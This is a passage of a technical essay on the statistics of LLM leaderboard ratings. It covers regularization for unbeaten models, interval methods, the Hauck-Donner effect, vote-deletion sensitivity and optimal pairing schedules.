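Any step that changes the total weight of the votes has the same effect. LMSYS duplicated every row to handle ties, and so does *SciArena*. Duplication doesn't change an unpenalized fit, but in a penalized fit it doubles the votes without doubling the penalty. With λ = 1/2, A's lead after winning 100–0 would rise from 680 to 778 points.

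Scaling the votes down has the opposite effect. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* weights its records so that every game its agents play has a total weight of 1, however many matches it includes. Its fit has no penalty, but with a penalty of λ = 1/2, 100 straight wins in one game would count as a single vote and give a lead of 117 points.

### Choosing the strength

Glickman offers a rule for people who would rather rely on judgement. Suppose A beats B in one game and we know nothing else about either. How likely is A to win the next one? If the answer is q, then since one win plus the pseudo-games gives a fitted chance of (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), the matching strength is

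δ = (1 − q)/(2q − 1)

| q | δ | A's lead after 100–0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 | 802 |
| 0.75 | 1/2 | 921 |
| 0.9 | 1/8 | 1,161 |
| 0.99 | 1/98 | 1,597 |

The rule is useful for exposing unreasonable settings. Setting δ near 0.01 means giving a model 99% odds after one vote, which few people would do. The rule is less useful for settling the size of a large lead, because reasonable people could choose 70% or 90% odds after one vote, and their ratings for the unbeaten model would differ by about 300 points.

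The alternative is to choose the penalty by cross-validation. The analyst splits the votes into, say, ten parts. For each candidate penalty, the analyst fits the ratings on nine parts and checks how much probability the fit gave to the votes in the tenth, repeating this until each part has been the test once. The analyst then chooses the penalty with the best total score.

Glickman tried this on the 2025 Major League Baseball season, with 30 teams and 2,430 games. No team was close to unbeaten, so the ordinary fit exists. It rated the best team, the Milwaukee Brewers, 1.365 above the worst, the Colorado Rockies. With a phantom strength of ρ = 40, selected by cross-validation, the gap was 0.887. On the Elo scale, the gap fell from 237 points to 154, and the Brewers' expected win rate against the Rockies fell from 80% to 71%. The cross-validated ridge reduced the gap to 0.820, and the pseudo-games,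 with δ = 1.26, reduced it to 0.907.

These three settings correspond to ridge strengths of about 10, 12 and 9 under the conversions given earlier, so their close agreement is expected. The rankings hardly changed, but the Philadelphia Phillies and Toronto Blue Jays, which were almost level in the ordinary fit, swapped places in all three regularized fits.

With ρ = 40, every team gets 40 wins and 40 losses against the phantom, which adds 2,400 invented results to the league's 2,430 real ones. That much regularization makes sense in baseball, where teams are close in strength and luck still has a large effect on the standings after a full season, but it would make no sense for a dominant model. If a leaderboard's operators tuned ρ on closely matched models and arrived at 40, a model that won all 100 comparisons on a two-model board would lead by 290 points, and the fitted ratings would imply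 16 expected losses.

Cross-validation can't choose the penalty strength from the unbeaten model's own votes either. If A has won all 100, every part contains only wins, so the smallest penalty always gives the test votes the highest probability and the procedure chooses the lowest value on the list. Glickman's list for δ began at 0.001, which would give exactly 2,000 points on the 100–0 record. A list that began at 0.0001 would give 2,400.

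If one vote changes, so that A has 99 wins and one loss, the best δ rises from the smallest value on the list to about 0.93. When the part with the loss is used as the test, the ratings are fitted only to wins, and a tiny penalty gives the loss a probability near zero. Small penalties therefore score very poorly. A's lead falls from 2,000 points to 686. Most of that drop comes from the loss itself, which would have lowered the lead to 798 points even with δ still at 0.001, and the stronger penalty accounts for the other 112.

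Glickman warns that cross-validation may be unstable for small or highly separated data, and recommends expert judgement or an explicit prior instead. He also suggests looking at the whole curve of cross-validation scores, not only its highest point. For an unbeaten model, the curve would keep rising as the penalty approaches zero, a clear sign that the votes can't determine what the penalty should be.

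Empirical Bayes estimates a prior distribution of abilities from the ratings of the players on the board, then uses it to adjust each rating. In Gu and Koenker's simulations with 100 players, this approach often recovered the true order better than plain maximum likelihood, mostly at intermediate numbers of games. But it starts from each player's maximum likelihood rating and standard error, and an unbeaten player has neither. Even if it could start from other estimates, a distribution learned from ordinary models would give little information about how far ahead an exceptional one could be.

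### What current leaderboards use

The strength of the penalty varies a lot between papers. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* uses λ = 0.01, which puts A 1,256 points ahead on the 100–0 record. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), which ranks models on converting documents to HTML, subtracts (0.001/2)Σθ², so its λ is 0.0005. On the same record, that would put A about 1,722 points ahead.

The setting in *AmbiHTMLBench* probably does no harm, because the outcomes are fractional. A proxy for human judgement estimates the probability that each answer is better, and the model receives that probability as its score. A model whose answers are always given a 0.98 probability of being better has an average score of 0.98 and a finite rating, even without a penalty. Separation would require estimates of exactly 0 or 1.

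*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses a penalty equal to λ = 1/2. It needs a penalty because it fits ratings to sets of comparisons that form a tree, with no loops, so some ordering always agrees with every result and the unpenalized fit never has a finite maximum. The paper chose this value after trying several. Stronger penalties made the results worse, and weaker ones made no difference. That is a sound reason for the choice in that task, but it also shows that overall performance can stay the same across settings that would move an unbeaten model's rating by hundreds of points.

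*DSArena* (2026), where users vote on data analyses written by AI agents, also regularizes its fit. *SciArena* and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* describe fits without a penalty. Scorio, a software package for ranking models, offers each of its formulas with or without a prior.

Arena's documentation suggests that its fit has no penalty. LMArena's announcement of Arena-Rank, the package behind all its boards, covers the Bradley–Terry fit, the extra weight for rarer match-ups and the closed-form intervals, but mentions no penalty. The example on LMArena's package page sets only the number of models and the significance level for the intervals. Arena has logged every change to its method since July 2025, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The entry for 23 July 2025 introduces the reweighting and the new intervals, and no entry up to late October 2026 announces a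 penalty.

Arena published a formula with a penalty in 2024, but for a different purpose. The formula belongs to an extended fit that rates the parts of a system together, such as a model and the tools it works with. The penalty, added to the summed loss, is λ times the length of the vector of strengths. Arena said it was meant to prevent overfitting and make the solution unique when samples are few.

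Arena-Rank could still apply a small penalty by default. The code is public, so anyone can check by running it on a made-up 100–0 record. A lead of 680 points would suggest λ = 1/2. A lead that kept growing as the solver's tolerance was tightened would mean there is no penalty.

The penalty makes no practical difference at the top of Arena's text board. If a model has 10,000 votes against closely matched opponents and sits 300 points above the average, a ridge penalty with λ = 1/2 moves its rating by about a tenth of a point. The penalty does matter for small boards, new categories and any model that almost never loses.

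### Whether a penalty invents evidence

One objection is that this makes up data. A has never lost to B, yet a fit with λ = 1/2 predicts that A will lose about one vote in 50, and those losses come only from a setting in the software. The published table then shows 680 points without distinguishing it from ratings based on thousands of real losses.

I think the objection is right about what the number means, but the fit should still include a penalty. Without one, the fit gives B zero probability of winning the next vote, and 100 votes are not enough evidence to rule out a win. If B then wins, the usual scoring rule, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to each outcome, gives the fit an infinitely bad score that no run of correct predictions can offset. Leaving the penalty out also involves an assumption. In Newman's analysis, maximum likelihood amounts to a prior that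 spreads its weight evenly over all strengths, and so puts nearly all of it on enormous ones.

Removing the models that prevent an ordinary fit also avoids inventing anything. In one of his own examples, Newman dropped three of 66 vervet monkeys from a study of dominance so that the fit would exist. This is reasonable for animals peripheral to the data, but on a leaderboard it would remove the model that readers most want to know about.

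The reason to use a penalty is therefore that it improves prediction, but this doesn't determine which penalty to use. If A's true win rate is 99%, pseudo-games with δ = 1 predict future votes almost as well as possible, while ridge with λ = 0.001 has an average penalty score about 66% above the minimum. If the true rate is 99.9%, ridge with λ = 0.01 is nearly perfect, while λ = 1/2 gives an average penalty score three times the minimum. The record of 100 straight wins is quite compatible with both rates, so we can't use it to choose among these settings.

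Gu and Koenker's rating of 86 journals in statistics and economics shows how a near-perfect record can mislead in the other direction. They counted each citation as a win for the journal cited. Two probability journals came out near the top because they almost never cite the others, even though the others seldom cite them. Strong shrinkage lowered their ranks and moved more mainstream journals up, but a standard statistical criterion for choosing the penalty favoured so little shrinkage that the top ten stayed in the same order. Choosing a penalty can't settle whether the two journals belong near the top, because that depends on what one means by influence.

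Glickman advises analysts to report how they chose the penalty's strength and to fit the ratings in several ways. The conclusion is probably sound if the results agree, but the comparisons need a closer look if they don't. On the 100–0 record, the fits all put A ahead but differ by about 1,000 points on the size of its lead. A leaderboard could print that range, or at least show the penalty next to the rating. Without the penalty, a reader can't tell whether a lead of 1,256 points on one board reflects a bigger advantage than a lead of 680 on another, or whether both come from 100 wins in a row.

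## How uncertain a near-perfect record is

Leaderboards show a margin next to each rating, such as 1,822 ± 15. These margins are fairly reliable for closely matched models. For a model with few or no losses, the standard calculations can give an infinite margin, a margin of zero, or a small margin around a number determined by the solver.

### Redrawing the votes

The bootstrap estimates how much a rating would change if the leaderboard had collected a different set of votes of the same kind. Nobody can rerun the voting, so the method treats the recorded votes as a stand-in for all the votes people might have cast:

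1. Pick one of the n recorded votes at random, put it back, and repeat until there are n votes. Some of the originals will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the ratings to this redrawn set.
3. Do this many times, say 1,000.
4. Sort the 1,000 ratings and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest is a 95% percentile interval.

If two models each win 500 of the 1,000 votes between them, the first model wins between 469 and 531 votes in about 95% of the redraws, so the interval for the rating gap runs from −22 to 22 points.

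When A has 100 wins and no losses against B, every redraw is also 100–0 because there are only wins to draw from. With a ridge penalty of λ = 1/2, all 1,000 fits put A 680 points ahead of B, so the interval runs from 680 to 680. A 5–0 record would also get a margin of error of zero. On a board with more models, the margin of error would be a little above zero, but only because the other votes vary between redraws.

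This can also affect methods built on the bootstrap. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* makes each model's interval a fixed multiple of its bootstrap standard error, so when the labels are plain wins and losses, an unbeaten model could end up with one of the narrowest intervals on the leaderboard.

A few losses cause the opposite trouble. If k of the n votes are losses, a redraw misses all of them with probability (1 − k/n)^n, which is close to e^−k:

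| Losses in the record | Redraws with no losses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.8% |

Without a penalty, each redraw with no losses has an infinite gap. The upper end of the interval is infinite whenever these make up more than 2.5% of the redraws, so it takes four losses to get a finite upper end. The number of wins makes almost no difference, and a 9,999–1 record has an infinite upper end just as 99–1 does. At 96–4, the interval runs from 424 to 798 points around an estimate of 552.

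Ties make a redraw with only wins less likely, because each tie counts as half a loss and the redraw has to miss all the ties as well as the losses. LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, which describes its leaderboard for AI-written web apps, reports a tie rate of 26%, compared with 35% on Chatbot Arena. A dominant model probably ties less often than that, but even four ties would be enough to make a redraw with only wins unlikely.

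A penalty makes every redraw finite, which hides the problem. These are the bootstrap intervals for a 99–1 record between two models:

| Penalty | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1/2 | 530 | 618 | 680 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 602 | 790 | 1,256 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.001 | 604 | 797 | 1,613 |
| None | 604 | 798 | infinite |

The upper ends are the ratings that each penalty gives to a 100–0 record. They depend on the software settings, and more redraws would not change them.

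### The closed-form interval

A closed-form interval needs no redraws. It relies on the shape of the log-likelihood around its peak. If the peak is sharp, a small change in the gap makes the votes much less probable, so the votes determine the gap well. For two models the curvature at the peak is n·p(1 − p), and the standard error of the gap is

174 / √(n·p(1 − p)) points

A 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With 1,000 votes:

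| Win rate | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | ±22 |
| 75% | 13 | ±25 |
| 90% | 18 | ±36 |
| 95% | 25 | ±49 |
| 99% | 55 | ±108 |
| 99.9% | 174 | ±341 |

A model with win rate p over n votes has about n(1 − p) losses, so the standard error of a very strong model's rating is roughly 174 Elo points divided by the square root of its losses. Estimating a rating from a 99% win rate takes about 25 times as many votes as estimating it equally precisely from a 50% win rate, unless the leaderboard finds opponents closer in strength.

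A board with many models needs a matrix version of the variance. LMSYS chose one called the sandwich, J⁻¹SJ⁻¹, in its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena. J is the curvature, a sum over votes of p(1 − p)·xxᵀ, where x is the vote's row in the regression table, with its +1 and −1. S is the same sum, but it replaces p(1 − p), the squared error expected if the Bradley–Terry formula is right, with (y − p)², the vote's actual squared error.

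When the formula holds, S and J are nearly equal and the variance reduces to J⁻¹. Statisticians like the sandwich because it stays valid in large samples even when the formula is wrong. It also accounts for ties. A tie between equal models matches the prediction exactly and adds nothing to S, so a tie rate of 35% narrows the margin by about a fifth.

For an unbeaten model, though, the sandwich formula greatly understates the uncertainty. Each of A's 100 wins adds (1 − p)² to S and p(1 − p) to J. The 1 − p cancels in the formula, leaving a standard error of 174/(p√n), or about 17 points wherever the solver stopped. A program that stopped at 1,600 would print 1,600 ± 34, even though an unbeaten record can't determine a rating. If A had lost one of the hundred votes, the same program would print 798 ± 342, a margin ten times wider.

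Using J⁻¹ alone would at least show that the rating is very uncertain, because the margin at 1,600 points would be about ±3,400. The sandwich margin is still too narrow with a ridge penalty, and λ = 1/2 gives a rating of 680 ± 28.

LMSYS compared sandwich and bootstrap intervals on a replay of 213,576 real votes, and the two often looked identical. The sandwich intervals were wider but steadier in small samples. They became slightly narrower in large samples, which is why LMSYS chose them. In simulations where LMSYS knew the true strengths, both kinds of interval contained them about as often as they should.

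Those simulations drew the models' strengths from a beta distribution, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Even the largest possible difference, 1, gives the stronger model only a 73% win rate, so no simulated model came close to winning every vote. LMSYS reports similar results for other settings and concludes that both intervals work under the conditions it expected to meet. That conclusion was reasonable for Chatbot Arena in early 2024, but the simulations don't show whether the intervals work for a record of 99–1.

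The public code kept using the bootstrap for some time after the paper. LMArena later replaced it with closed-form intervals in Arena-Rank, and says this is one reason the new package runs more than 30 times faster. Running Arena-Rank on the made-up 100–0 record that would reveal a hidden penalty would also show whether it reports a tiny margin of error for an unbeaten model.

### Checking the formula against Arena's boards

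In the last week of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's front-end coding board with 1,822 ± 15 points from 2,159 votes, as IT之家 reported. The formula gives ±14.7 at a 50% win rate, but the leader must win more often than that. Its rating implies a 74% win rate against the 30th model, and using that rate would raise the margin to ±16.7. Adding ties at the old WebDev rate would lower it to about ±14. The reported ±15 fits the formula, but one row is too little to show which of these assumptions is closest to the truth.

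Other rows from the same week are more informative:

| Model | Board | Votes | Printed margin | Formula at 50%, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Front-end | 2,159 | ±15 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Front-end | 5,121 | ±11 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 (Max 0902) | Front-end | 26,061 | ±6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Text | 4,255 | ±10 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Text | 5,611 | ±8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text | 84,109 | ±3 | 2.3 |

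Without ties, the formula gives its narrowest margin at a 50% win rate, and Gemini 4 Neon's margin is smaller than that. Models with many votes have wider margins than the formula predicts, probably because it treats the opponents' ratings as known. A model's own votes can't remove the uncertainty in those ratings, and Arena adds some more uncertainty by giving extra weight to rare match-ups.

None of these models is close to unbeaten. If Claude Fable 5.2 had won 99% of its 2,159 votes, it would have lost about 22, and its rating's margin of error would be ±74 points.

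### Why a symmetric margin misleads

The closed-form interval for a 99–1 record is 798 ± 342, or 456 to 1,140 points. This interval is symmetric, but it should extend less far below the estimate and further above it. If the true gap were 456 points, A would have less than a 1% chance of losing at most once in 100 votes. If it were 1,140, A would still have a 13% chance of losing at least once.

For a near-perfect record, the log-likelihood falls steeply toward smaller rating gaps, where A would be expected to lose more often than it did, and slowly toward larger ones. A single curvature value can't describe both sides.

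This also distorts tests of whether one model is better than another. The usual test, called the Wald test, divides the gap by its standard error and treats a large result as strong evidence. Look at what happens over 100 votes:

| Record | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74–26 | 182 | 40 | 4.6 | 24 |
| 92–8 | 424 | 64 | 6.6 | 83 |
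| 99–1 | 798 | 175 | 4.6 | 127 |

By the Wald test, winning 99 votes out of 100 is no better evidence of superiority than winning 74. Past some point, the standard error of the estimated rating gap grows faster than the gap itself, so additional wins lower the test statistic. The statisticians Walter Hauck and Allan Donner described this in 1977, and it is now called the Hauck-Donner effect.

Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, revisits Hauck and Donner's original example of two groups of 100 people, in which 25 of the first group have some outcome. As the number with that outcome in the second group increases, the Wald statistic rises until the number reaches about 91, then falls. Yee proves that in tables like this the statistic can start to fall only when the log odds ratio is at least 2, or 347 Elo points. For two models compared directly, it starts to fall at a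 gap of 417 points, or a win rate of about 92%, however many votes there are.

The likelihood-ratio statistic, in the last column of the table, doesn't reverse direction. It is twice the difference between the log-likelihood at the best fit and at a gap of zero, and Yee shows that it is immune to the effect in the original example. Yee's R package, VGAM, can also check a fitted regression for the effect, which is useful because the effect is hard to predict on a board with many models.

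### Limits that still work

A simpler question is how low A's true win rate could be before 100 straight wins would be a fluke.

If A wins each vote with probability p, the chance of 100 wins in a row is p^100. This chance is 5% at p = 0.9705, which corresponds to a gap of 607 points. Any smaller gap would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so 607 is a one-sided 95% lower bound on the gap. The calculation is exact and needs no penalty or solver.

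| Record | 95% lower bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 34 |
| 50–0 | 484 |
| 100–0 | 607 |
| 1,000–0 | 1,009 |
| 10,000–0 | 1,409 |

These bounds rise with the number of straight wins, whereas the unpenalized fit gives 5–0 and 5,000–0 records the same infinite rating. Except for the shortest runs, the bound is close to 400·log₁₀(n/3), where n is the number of straight wins, so ten times as many wins add about 400 points.

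The votes support a gap of at least 607 points, but they give no matching upper bound because a wider gap always fits a perfect record better.

With one or more losses there is an upper limit as well. The exact binomial method finds the highest and lowest win rates at which the observed number of losses, or something more extreme, would still have at least a 2.5% chance. A profile-likelihood interval works for whole boards. The analyst fixes the leader's rating at some trial value, refits all the other models around it, and notes how far the log-likelihood has dropped from its maximum. All trial values with a drop of less than 1.92 belong to the 95% interval. The methods compare like this, with 2.5% allowed on each side:

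| Method | 99–1 | 100–0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, no penalty | 604 to infinity | every redraw infinite |
| Closed form, sandwich | 456 to 1,140 | ±34 around the solver's stopping point |
| Profile likelihood | 538 to 1,297 | 685 to infinity |
| Exact binomial | 496 to 1,439 | 570 to infinity |

(The exact bound for 100–0 is 570 here instead of 607 because the table uses two-sided intervals.)

The profile interval is too optimistic for a perfect record. Its cutoff, a drop of 1.92 in log-likelihood, excludes only gaps at which 100 straight wins would have less than about a 15% chance, and an event with a 15% chance is not unusual. The exact method is safer, and it extends roughly to an unbeaten model with several opponents. The lower bound is then the rating at which the leader would have a 5% chance of winning all its votes, with the opponents' ratings held fixed.

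### Rank spreads

Most readers care more about ranks than margins, so Arena turns its intervals into ranks. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS ranked each model at one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. Strictly, this method needs wider intervals that all hold at once, which give a 95% chance that the ranking doesn't understate any model. LMSYS reported the ordinary intervals as well because the corrected ones were looser.

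LMArena later split this information into a raw rank, which is the model's place when the board is sorted by rating, and a rank spread. The best rank in the spread is the same count as before. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end. LMArena considers two models tied if their spreads overlap.

In the 16 December 2025 update of LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard*, the leader scored 1,518 ± 13 and had a rank spread of 1 to 1. The runner-up scored 1,485 ± 17, so the two intervals were three points apart. The runner-up and the three models below it all had rank spreads of 2 to 5. On the front-end board of late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were two points apart with overlapping intervals, so both had rank spreads of 1 to 2.

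A rank spread is only as reliable as the intervals used to compute it. Suppose A and B have each met only a weak model, W, whose rating is held fixed. A has won 99–1 and B has won 95–5. The closed-form intervals run from 456 to 1,140 points above W for A and from 356 to 668 for B. They overlap, so both models get a spread of 1 to 2. If A had won its last vote too, the sandwich method could give it 1,600 ± 34 and rank it first alone. One extra win in a hundred shouldn't be enough to decide the ranking. Under the exact method, a 100–0 record only establishes that A is at least 570 points above W, which is well inside B's interval.

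### How few votes can change the leader

All these intervals describe what would happen with another random sample of votes. The ranking may also depend on a handful of particular votes, which is a separate concern. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated each vote's influence with a formula, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to check that the leader had changed.

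Deleting two votes from Arena-55k, a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, was enough to change the leader. Both were losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena, and without them it overtook the other version. Random deletions rarely change the leader. Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random 100 times on each of nine datasets, including two from sport. The leader never changed on eight of them, and on Arena-55k it stayed the same 77% of the time.

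Those two votes mattered so much because their outcomes were unexpected. Deleting a vote moves the ratings roughly in proportion to y − p, the difference between the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the fitted probability of a win. If a model has 990 wins and 10 losses against one opponent, deleting a loss raises its rating lead by 18 points, while deleting a win lowers it by about 0.2. Changing a win to a loss lowers the lead by 17 points.

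In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, published in May 2026, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi tested reversals as well as deletions. Their counts for changing the top model stand here beside the earlier ones:

| Dataset | Votes | Reversals (2026) | Deletions (2026) | Deletions (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-55k | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
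| Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | 18 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | 92 |

On WebDev Arena, displacing the leader took 15 times as many deleted votes as reversed votes, compared with at most twice as many on the other boards. A leader that seldom loses could produce this pattern. If its fitted chance of winning a vote is p, deleting that win lowers its win total relative to expectation by only 1 − p, while reversing the win lowers it by 1. A 15-to-1 ratio would therefore require the deleted wins to have an average fitted chance of about 93%.

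That explanation doesn't hold up well. The best model in LMArena's account of WebDev Arena, the somewhat later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average win rate of 76%, which would give a ratio of about 4. The ratio of 15 also appears between ranks 12 and 13, where the leader's record should hardly matter. Swapping those two models took 342 deletions or 23 reversals under a stricter test, which requires the lower model's interval to end up entirely above the higher one's.

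Huang and colleagues changed the WebDev leader by deleting 18 votes. They list the votes and checked the result by refitting. Both papers used the same 10,501 votes and counted ties as half-wins, so the 179 found by the 2026 search can't be the smallest number that works. With 18, the ratio is 1.5, in line with the other boards. The 2026 search probably missed the smaller set, which can happen because both papers choose votes by an approximate influence score. Every number in the table is therefore an upper limit on the number of deletions needed.

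A large lead protects first place. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model from Arena-55k, changing the leader required deleting 38 comparisons instead of two. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it required deleting 63. But a few results can still greatly change the size of a large lead. Bringing the 990–10 model level with its opponent would require reversing 490 of its wins, while deleting its 10 losses would make its lead infinite.

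### When votes are not independent

The calculations so far treat votes as independent, but the same person may vote many times, and different people may enter the same prompt. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each. If a user's votes tend to go the same way, they contain less information than the same number of votes from different users.

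Repeated prompts were a bigger issue on WebDev Arena, where many users clicked the sample prompts on the main screen. When LMArena removed the duplicates, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but the rankings barely changed, apart from a few swaps such as DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o. If the repeats added no information, the margins of error should be 30% wider than those calculated from all the votes. The right increase is probably between zero and 30%, because a repeat can still add information when two people disagree about the same pair of apps.

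This correction is modest for ordinary models but can be drastic for a near-perfect record, because a few users or prompts may account for all the losses. Suppose a model has 20 losses, all from one user who dislikes its style. The ordinary bootstrap almost never leaves out all 20. A bootstrap that resamples whole users, which is the better method here, leaves that user out 37% of the time, so the upper end of the interval is infinite again. The rule of four losses therefore becomes a rule of about four users, or four prompts, with losses.

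The lower bound weakens too. If A's 100 straight wins came from 10 users who each voted ten times and always preferred the same model, they count as only ten wins, and the bound drops from 607 points to 183. The sandwich can be corrected similarly by adding up each user's values of (y − p)·x before multiplying them out in S, but its margin for an unbeaten model is still too small.

An AI judge is the extreme case, since one "user" casts every vote. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* gives an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that scores models by their win rate against a fixed opponent. Gemini 2.5 won 79.0% ± 2% of its comparisons with one judge and 49.1% ± 2.5% with another. On the Elo scale, the first result is a lead of 230 points with a margin of about 21, and the lead disappears with the second judge. Redrawing the votes doesn't measure this uncertainty, because every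 redraw keeps the same judge. The paper also used plain win, tie and loss labels to build intervals wide enough to cover the human ratings of about 90% of models. The typical interval was between 132 and 261 points wide, depending on the judge.

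## Which pairings measure a large gap best

A leaderboard can choose which models to compare. If the Bradley–Terry formula is true, that choice doesn't affect the value that the fitted gap converges to as votes accumulate, because every chain of comparisons between two models adds up to the same gap. If the formula doesn't fit, the choice can shift the ratings themselves. The choice also affects precision. For a gap of 1,200 points, a good schedule of pairings needs about a ninth as many votes as direct comparisons to measure the gap equally precisely.

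### The information in one vote

The information in a vote is p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's chance of winning, so an even match gives the most information. With n votes between two models, the variance of the estimated gap is 1/(n·p(1 − p)), in squared units of θ. The closed-form margins use this variance.

| Rating gap | Favourite's win rate | Information per vote | Votes needed to match one vote between equals |
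|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 3 |
| 600 | 97% | 0.030 | 8.4 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.0098 | 26 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 250 |

A vote between a very strong and a very weak model adds little information about the size of the gap, because the stronger model wins almost every time. It wins 99.0% of votes at a gap of 800 points and 99.4% at 900, so only its rare losses help to distinguish the two. Between closely matched models, a difference of 100 points moves the win rate from 50% to 64%, which is detectable after a few dozen votes.

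### Direct votes and chains

Suppose A is 800 points above B, so its odds of beating B are 100 to 1, and the leaderboard can collect N votes. If every vote compares A with B, the variance of the estimated gap is 102/N.

Suppose a third model, M, is rated halfway between A and B, and the leaderboard splits its N votes evenly between A against M and M against B. The models in each pair are 400 points apart, so the odds are 10 to 1 and each vote provides 10/121 units of information. The variance of each measured gap is therefore 12.1/(N/2), or 24.2/N. The gap from A to B is the sum of these two gaps, and the variances of independent measurements add, so its variance is 48.4/N. Measuring the gap through M takes fewer than half as many votes as comparing A with B directly to the same precision.

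Adding more links eventually makes the estimate less precise. With three evenly spaced models in between, each of the four links gets only N/4 votes, and the total variance rises to 88/N.

| Gap | Links | Length of each link | Variance × N | 95% margin with 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 102 | ±109 |
| 800 | 2 | 400 | 48 | ±75 |
| 800 | 3 | 267 | 62 | ±85 |
| 800 | 4 | 200 | 88 | ±101 |
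| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,002 | ±341 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 600 | 135 | ±125 |
| 1,200 | 3 | 400 | 109 | ±112 |
| 1,200 | 4 | 300 | 125 | ±120 |

At 1,200 points, the variance with direct votes is about nine times the variance with three links.

How long should a link be? Write D for the whole gap in units of θ and split it into k equal links. For a link of length d, 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 4·cosh²(d/2), where cosh x is (e^x + e^−x)/2. Each link gets N/k votes, so the k links together have a variance of

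k² · 4·cosh²(D/2k) / N

Let x = D/2k, which is half the length of a link. The variance becomes

(D²/N) · (cosh x / x)²

D and N are fixed, so the best link is the one that makes cosh x / x smallest. Its derivative is zero when x·sinh x = cosh x, or

x·tanh x = 1

The solution is x ≈ 1.20. The best link is twice that, 2.40 units of θ, or about 417 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 92%. The Wald statistic starts to fall at the same gap because both results come from finding the gap with the smallest standard error relative to its size.

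Links don't have to be exactly this length, since any length between 300 and 550 points requires at most 15% more votes than the ideal. With ideal links, N votes measure the whole gap with a standard error of 1.51/√N times its size, so 10,000 votes give a standard error of about 1.5% of the gap, however large it is. If voters compare the two models directly, every additional 400 points in the gap multiplies the number of votes needed for a given margin of error by about ten.

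Comparing A and B through a model halfway between them saves votes only when they are more than about 578 points apart, which corresponds to a 96.5% win rate for A. Above that, even a model far from the midpoint can help. If M is 600 points below A and 200 above B, the variance of the estimated gap is lowest when 71% of the votes go to comparing A with M. It is then 66/N, well below the 102/N from direct votes.

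### The best schedule for a whole board

Leaderboard operators usually want all the ratings to be precise, not only one gap. In *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) studied what share of votes each pair should get to minimize the joint uncertainty about all the ratings. For four equally strong models, every pair should get the same share. As the models' ratings spread out, the best schedule drops pairs one at a time until only models adjacent in rating are compared. In one example, the first pair drops out when the top and bottom models are about 300 points apart, and only the adjacent pairs remain from about 630 points.

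They also found that giving every pair the same number of votes takes up to twice as many votes as the best schedule when four models are very far apart. Only three of the six pairs are neighbours, so half the votes go to match-ups that give hardly any information. The waste grows with the number of models. Ten widely spaced models have 45 pairs, of which nine are neighbours, so by the same reasoning an equal split would take five times as many votes as the best schedule.

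These schedules depend on the ratings that the votes are supposed to measure. Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment to place the models roughly before choosing the pairs.

*Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) writes the information from a chain as a matrix that also describes electrical networks, so a leaderboard can be pictured as a circuit. Each pair of models is a wire that conducts better when the pair has more votes and closer ratings. The variance of the estimated gap between two models is the resistance between them. Resistances add along a chain, and a second route between the same models lowers the total.

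### A leader with no close rival

Any chain of comparisons linking the leader to another model must include votes from the leader's own matches. If its nearest rival is 800 points behind, the information in each of those votes is at most 0.0098, and better scheduling of matches among the other models can't make up for that. Measuring the lead to within 50 points either way requires at least about 190 votes from the leader's matches if its nearest rival is equally strong, 560 if the rival is 400 points behind, 4,700 at 800 points and 46,000 at 1,200.

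The only easy solution is to add a new model rated between the leader and the rest. A competitor may release one, but a weaker version of the leader might also work. Arena already lists some models at more than one effort setting, such as Claude Opus 5 at "high" and "max". If a low-effort version of a dominant model were rated a few hundred points below the full version, it would be a good link to the rest of the board.

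Retiring middling models makes a large gap harder to measure. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models, or if more than three providers offered a strictly better model for the same price or less. Models that newer ones have overtaken often connect the top of the board to the bottom.

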